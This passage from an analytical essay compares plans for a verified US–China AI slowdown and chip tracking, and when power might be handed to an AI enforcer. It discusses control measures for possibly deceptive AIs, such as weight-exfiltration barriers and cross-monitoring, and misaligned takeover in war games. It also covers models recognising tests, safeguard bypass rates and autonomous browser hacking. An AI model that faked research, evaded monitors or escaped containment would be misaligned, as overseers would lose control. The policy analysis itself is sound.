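Governments could keep enforcement for themselves until alignment is solved. Two American nonprofits have written detailed plans for this. Under either plan, the United States and China would need to verify where the AI chips are and what they are doing, which is much easier than verifying what an AI system would do with power.

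### A halt led by the United States and China

The first plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its leaders argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

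They would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, or a million billion billion. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By their figures, the ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

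The lower threshold helps catch the operator in the earlier example, who trained two models at 90 per cent of the cap and merged them. Both runs would be far above 10²², so inspectors would be watching from the start. To avoid inspection altogether, the operator would have to split a run of 10²⁴ calculations into at least 100 pieces.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If they made training three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit would, after two years, achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁴ calculations do today, nearly twice what gpt-oss-120B used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and might miss a small, loyal team.

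Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and the coalition would gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory onward. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run the agreement, and each country could also check the other independently.

Other countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, then turn to sanctions, visa bans and export controls. If these failed, it would disrupt a dangerous project, possibly with military action as a last resort.

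This looks strong against weaker states, but much less so against the two leaders. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run, neither could outvote the other on a council of two. Each would have to rely on what it could do to the other, as in the nuclear treaties between the superpowers.

Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit the political will doesn't exist. They offer a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. They also acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, sacrifice useful AI and risk leaking secrets.

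### Plan A

The second plan is *AI 2040*, a story published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the story, superintelligence is delayed from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) follows the scenario and its supplements year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Within a year, investigators account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute (about $18 million worth). They can't trace about 1 per cent of sales. Satellite images lead them to half of the missing chips, and the two governments offer money and amnesty for the rest.

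All training stops in the meantime. Existing models keep serving customers, in data centres that the other side has fitted with devices to detect training. The scenario's checks overlap with the layers that Baker and colleagues propose. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out that if the devices aren't ready, inspectors could confirm that the chips are switched off and cold. But that would be expensive, because the chips would earn nothing for the six to 18 months that a crash programme might take.

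Training resumes in 2030, in data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies publish their training methods and what their research data centres are doing, but not the weights or their customers' conversations. This lets rivals catch up, so nobody builds a decisive lead, and lets anyone look for signs that an AI has a hidden loyalty. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and other governments can see what it allows.

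The build-up of chips makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous than having no deal. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore puts each country's new data centres where the rival could destroy them without attacking that country's home territory, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

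### When the AIs get power

Plan A does eventually give AI systems power over governments. In 2035, once AI matches the best human experts in every field, the companies stop making it more capable and set huge numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

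People would have to know that the AIs weren't faking the research, which again raises the circular problem of checking AIs with other AIs. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the proposed answer in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. Guards would search staff for memory sticks, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for anything suspicious and report it to people. Alexander says this would not contain a superintelligence, but could contain systems at the level of top human experts. It would take much more care than Anthropic took with the test models it accidentally left online.

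Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, which the scenario places around 2040, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Leaders keep control of ordinary policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Alexander argues that people are the ones who break deals, cheat and start nuclear wars, so aligned AIs with the final say could prevent these things. This is close to a machine enforcer, and as Hamamoto describes the ending, people could no longer shut down all the AI systems if they wanted to.

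In Alexander's account, the handover comes before superintelligence, because an alignment method that works for expert-level AI may fail for a far more capable system. The AIs in the story start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander would let them take until 2100 if needed. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause continues and the handover doesn't happen.

The difficulty is deciding when to be "very certain". In the best case, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction. Without a proof, they would be judging AIs that had never held real power. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story, and that its writers would too.

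### The authors' own odds

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

A supplement to the scenario is slightly gloomier. Five of the authors put the chance of adoption between 3 and 15 per cent. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each of the options open to an American president in 2029:

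| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. On these figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by about five points. The estimates are judgements by people who designed the plan, and Kokotajlo has already revised the estimate of adoption, according to the legal site Lawfare.

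### Evidence that nobody acts on

Both plans are better at exposing a breach than at getting anyone to stop it. Exposure alone didn't stop North Korea's bomb or Australia's Robodebt scheme. Officials who can see all the evidence may still interpret it in the way that suits them, especially if their own companies stand to gain.

In Kokotajlo's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which makes them much more capable but breaks the existing alignment techniques. Everyone can see this in the published logs. The Chinese regulator thinks the method is safe, but the American government doesn't. The Americans can complain and threaten tariffs, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would destroy all the chips over this.

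The authors think Plan A is most likely to fail through a mistake of this kind, in which regulators approve a dangerous system. They would give regulators more time and better critics. Rival companies would have a motive to point out the danger, as opposing lawyers do in court, and the public could read the same logs. This should catch many honest errors, but critics can't make a government act.

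The threat to destroy compute is supposed to deter a race to superintelligence. A government that carries it out can expect to lose its own new data centres in return. If that loss is 10 and the harm from a rival's superintelligence is 100, the government should act once it thinks the chance of that harm is above 10 per cent. If its economy comes to depend on AI and the loss grows to 50, it should wait until the chance is above 50 per cent. In the scenario, AI and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. The threat would therefore become harder to believe just as the extra chips made a race faster.

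Tom Davidson makes a related objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented runaway AI progress, building a huge stock could make it possible and greatly raise the risk of a takeover. Davidson would allow better software instead of more chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but prefers chips because governments can destroy them but can't uninvent an algorithm. Safer ways of training AI might also need ten times as much compute.

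Kokotajlo accepts that a government might call its rivals' bluff, but argues that the rivals would let it go ahead only if they thought things would probably be fine. This argument relies on the rivals judging the danger correctly. Kokotajlo also wants destruction to be very costly, so that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute. A government could perhaps impose a smaller penalty by withholding the codes for a week. That threat would be easier to believe, but also easier to abuse.

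Kokotajlo advises anyone whose greatest fear is mistaken regulators to prefer a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S and which resembles MIRI's agreement. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future yet written, but doubts that it would work. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, though the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

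The AI Futures Project's main argument against a shutdown is that it wouldn't last. The group has run about ten war games in which the United States and China start by agreeing to something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without making research public and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. A few games can't show how real governments would behave, but START and the Iran deal also ended when governments changed their minds.

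### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Americans could object that Plan A gives away their country's lead in algorithms and lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In the scenario's versions of Plans B and C, negotiations fail because Washington refuses such inspections. Kokotajlo replies that the deal would preserve the American lead in chips and the two sides could bargain over the rest. A president who doesn't fear losing control of AI might still fear a world war or a chief executive with an army of AIs.

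Kokotajlo tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. But Chinese leaders also have less reason to sign if they believe time is on their side, as he thinks they probably do. That might change if they concluded they couldn't catch up, or if more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face convinced them that nobody can control these systems. A willing government would still have to prove it was keeping the deal. Chip smuggling makes this harder, because Beijing may not know where all of China's chips are.

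Canadian voters might not want thousands of Chinese data centres in a place chosen because the United States could easily seize it. Kokotajlo answers that another country would accept them in exchange for money and influence over AI. That seems plausible, though the host would also gain the power to destroy the data centres. Mowshowitz tells people who say that America or China would never agree that they should then find an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't make agreement more likely.

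Actual diplomacy is far behind either plan. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and their negotiators discussed the subject during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The incident channel and the November round of talks followed from the September summit. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been launched.

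Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Six days later, though, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a warning is also much weaker than an inspection, because the government whose model caused the incident decides whether to send it.

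Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. One rule might limit research and training to 20 per cent of a company's compute, down from perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by a quarter to a half. It would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much American work. The United States could do this without a treaty, and doing so would give China some evidence that an American offer to slow down was serious.

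## Whether gradual trust can keep pace with the spread of dangerous AI

The United States could slow its own companies without anyone's consent, but every larger step towards an enforcer needs another government's trust, which takes years to build. Meanwhile, abilities that only the first developers had are spreading to many others. If they spread much faster than trust grows, governments may have to choose between an enforcer nobody has verified and a world in which thousands of people can launch attacks that once required a state.

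### Followers are months behind

Open-weight models are the main channel of diffusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public proprietary model that scored at least as well as an open model to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release shows no steady trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, whose weights came out on 1 December. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

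Hacking ability matters more here than general scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the July study that found a gap of four to seven months, warned that open models might not match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within about half a year, an open model nearly matched it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

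Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a sealed test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human help. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and the model worked backwards from the fix to the flaw. It did not succeed against Chrome.

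Governments can still force a company to switch off a closed model. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced Anthropic to disable both. Nobody can do this to GLM-5.3, because its users have their own copies, and they can also remove the safeguards.

The cost of running a model with a given ability is falling too. AISI compared the prices of two models on tasks that both solved every time. The closed model, Opus 4.5, cost $12.50 per task, while the open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold difference compares advertised prices at one moment and isn't a trend. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved about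 every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold saving each year before counting better chips.

### Why falling costs also help the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developers, gets more from the compute they already have (the performance effect).

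Suppose a leader has 100 times as much compute as a small laboratory, and methods become three times as efficient every year. The laboratory could train today's leading model in about 4.2 years. By then the leader would get 100 times as much from its own chips, so the laboratory would still be 4.2 years behind. Hundreds of other laboratories might also be able to train today's leading model by then. Real followers trail by months because they also copy methods and train on the leaders' outputs.

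Whether the performance effect is reassuring depends on the danger. A cheat who wants to overpower other states needs more capable AI than they have, so an enforcer that runs on most of the world's chips can stay ahead. Someone who wants to release a virus needs only to reach a fixed level of skill, and a better model elsewhere doesn't help the victims much. The enforcer could therefore stay ahead of cheating states and still arrive too late to prevent the release of a virus.

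Growth in compute mostly strengthens the leaders. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the compute that has reached any country since 2022 at 72 per cent, and China's at about 10. But growth in compute also makes stolen or downloaded models more useful, because running them takes chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

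### What chip controls change

Chinese developers had got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

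A doubling would be a large effect, since Moonshot makes some of the best open models. But the estimate is one company's reported expectation, and other Chinese developers may have more chips of their own. The rule also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

The rule could both help and hurt an agreement. A data centre that needs a licence must identify its customers, which gives inspectors a record to start from. But if Chinese developers turn to domestic chips instead, more of the world's compute will come from factories that only Beijing can monitor. A government that has just lost access to foreign chips may also see an American offer to count everyone's chips as another way to hold it back.

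### How long chips can be counted

Every plan that leaves enforcement to humans depends on knowing where the chips are. According to Scott Alexander's account of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, the planners estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that if a government hid the rest and used them for the most dangerous military AI it could build, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

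The hidden 1.5 per cent of today's compute is roughly what the whole world had three and a half years ago, based on Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, within four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips can do now.

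The planners' longer estimate could still be right, because the hidden project would be competing with everyone who held the other 98.5 per cent, and their methods would be improving too. Software progress might also slow under an agreement. But Plan A has companies publish their methods, which would give the hidden project much of what it couldn't discover with so few chips. A decade therefore seems somewhat optimistic.

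Chip tracking eventually stops working altogether. Alexander expects trustless deals to become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, and thinks this is at most a few decades away. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

These views differ over how fast AI will progress. A single room could hold 64 Nvidia H200 chips, which would do about 10²⁴ calculations in a year at half their top speed. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that training a dangerous AI takes 10²⁸ calculations today, or 10,000 times as many. If better methods cut the calculations needed to a third each year, and the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, then in a little over six years a roomful of chips at the same price could train a dangerous AI within a year. If an agreement slows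 those yearly gains from threefold to 1.5 times and from 1.4 to 1.2 times, reaching that point takes nearly 16 years. An agreement that slows research as well as counting chips would therefore keep chip counts useful for longer.

Nuclear inspection took 36 years to expand from research reactors to the Additional Protocol. Even in the slower case, governments have less than half that time. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is only one or two years away, so equipment is unlikely to be the main source of delay. The agreement also has to survive while trust builds, and the United States left the Iran deal after about three years.

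### When to hand over

A simple model shows how these speeds interact. Suppose that handing power to an enforcer today would end in disaster with probability m, because the enforcer might be misaligned. Research and testing reduce that risk at a rate r a year. Each year of waiting carries a separate danger h, from war, a secret project or the spread of dangerous AI. If governments hand over after t years, the total risk is roughly

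m × e^(−rt) + h × t.

Adding the two risks overstates the total a little when they are large. The total is smallest when a further month of waiting adds as much danger as it removes, which happens at

t = ln(mr / h) / r.

Suppose m is 40 per cent and r is 0.5, so the handover risk falls by about 39 per cent a year. If h is 2 per cent, the best delay is 4.6 years and the total risk is 13 per cent. If h is 10 per cent, the best delay is 1.4 years and the total risk is 34 per cent. Faster diffusion therefore makes the best handover date earlier and the total risk higher. In the second case, governments would hand over while the chance of misalignment was still 20 per cent, ten times what the leader in the earlier example would accept.

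How long agreements last gives some idea of h, the yearly chance of disaster. A deal that lasts 20 years on average has about a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If 40 per cent of collapses ended in disaster, h would be 2 per cent. At the same 40 per cent, a deal that lasts four years on average would have an h of 10 per cent.

The model's weakest assumption is that governments learn by waiting. If r were 0.05, the handover risk would take 14 years to halve, which is closer to the pace of nuclear inspection. With h at 2 per cent, mr would equal h and the best delay would be zero. Under the model, a government should then hand over at once, despite a 40 per cent chance of disaster, because nobody is learning quickly enough to make waiting worthwhile, and that can't be good advice.

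In practice, r depends on how people use the time. A government that waits without funding research learns very little. The risk could even rise if models became better at recognising tests, or harder to monitor, faster than researchers improved their methods. AISI's tests have already found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The bad advice comes from the model's other flaw, its omission of the choice of never handing over. If the yearly danger, h, stayed at even 2 per cent, that choice would make disaster nearly certain in the end. But if better defences halved h every four years from that level, the total danger of waiting would never exceed about 12 per cent, however long governments waited.

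Testing may also be unable to bring the handover risk close to zero. In the earlier example of a system that might be hiding its aims, no clean record could bring the chance of deception below about 5.3 per cent. The last row of this table uses that figure as a floor:

| Danger of waiting | Lowest handover risk that testing can reach | Best delay before a handover | Total risk with that delay | Total risk without any handover |
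|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0% | 1.4 years | 34% | near certainty in the end |
| 2% a year | 0% | 4.6 years | 13% | near certainty in the end |
| 2% a year, halving every 4 years | 0% | 7.0 years | 9% | 12% |
| 2% a year, halving every 4 years | 5.3% | 6.6 years | 14% | 12% |

If the danger falls over time and the risk of handing over control never drops below some minimum, never handing over is slightly safer than handing over at the best moment. This comparison uses invented numbers, but the case for an enforcer still depends as much on whether the world can become safer without one as on whether anyone can verify the enforcer.

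### What a pause buys

Governments or companies could also directly slow the development of dangerous AI. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the model used gives a slightly low figure. The company is still doing research, so most of the work that leads to the next advance continues.

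Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Lifland projects that the 14-day wait, if companies kept it up throughout, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated research by about two months and the automation of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

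The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems began to improve themselves, so waits of 14 days each would total 12 weeks.

In the handover model with r at 0.5, three extra days of research would lower a 40 per cent handover risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, two months by about three points, and five months by seven to eight. So the longer waiting period could be worth having if people use the time well, but it has to apply to everyone. If American developers stopped for three months on their own, the best open model could catch up by Raschka's measure, although followers that learn from the leaders would probably slow down too.

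Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and warns against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that slowing down at home could make the risk very small, but thinks that would take many years, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The evidence about the size of the lead favors Lifland's argument, unless alignment turns out to be much easier than most researchers expect.

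Nobody yet has good tools for a joint slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

### Faster checking

AI systems could speed up verification too. They can write monitoring software, search for flaws in a sealed device and design tests for a suspicious data centre. But building trust also takes negotiation, ratification and training. Suppose an inspection system needs two years of engineering, followed by three years for those other steps. If AI made only the engineering ten times as fast, the total would fall from five years to 3.2.

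Tools that speed up inspections would probably speed up the development of dangerous AI more, because AI research has fewer steps that must wait for a parliament. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by doing the slow parts first. They could agree on inspection rules, choose the inspectors and pass the laws while the inspection devices are still in development, then add each device when it is ready.

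### Defences that need no enforcer

Resilience means making society better able to withstand harmful uses of AI, and it works without a treaty. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders before anyone else could get a similar model, and the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders this head start. It lasts four to seven months, which is long enough to find many flaws but perhaps not to fix them everywhere. The Firefox test shows that publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, so the speed of updates matters as much as the number of flaws found.

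Some defences take much longer than others. A software company can send out a fix within days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to produce and distribute even when everything goes well. A delay in the spread of dangerous AI that gives companies enough time to fix their browsers could be too short for a health ministry to vaccinate people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to reform their institutions. If they are right, the danger of waiting grows more slowly than benchmark scores suggest, and governments have more time to build trust.

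Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, which have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before AI changes much, than for criminals, who can download GLM-5.3 and use it without anyone's approval. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking is checkable, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, while whether an enforcer is aligned is an open-ended question. AI may therefore keep getting better at breaking into systems faster than it gets better at helping governments decide what to trust.

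Resilience would also do only part of an enforcer's job. Patched software, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease surveillance would reduce the harm from attacks by small groups, which are the main danger from the spread of dangerous AI. They would help much less against a state that had gained a decisive advantage through a secret project, and agreements about chips would still have to address that threat.
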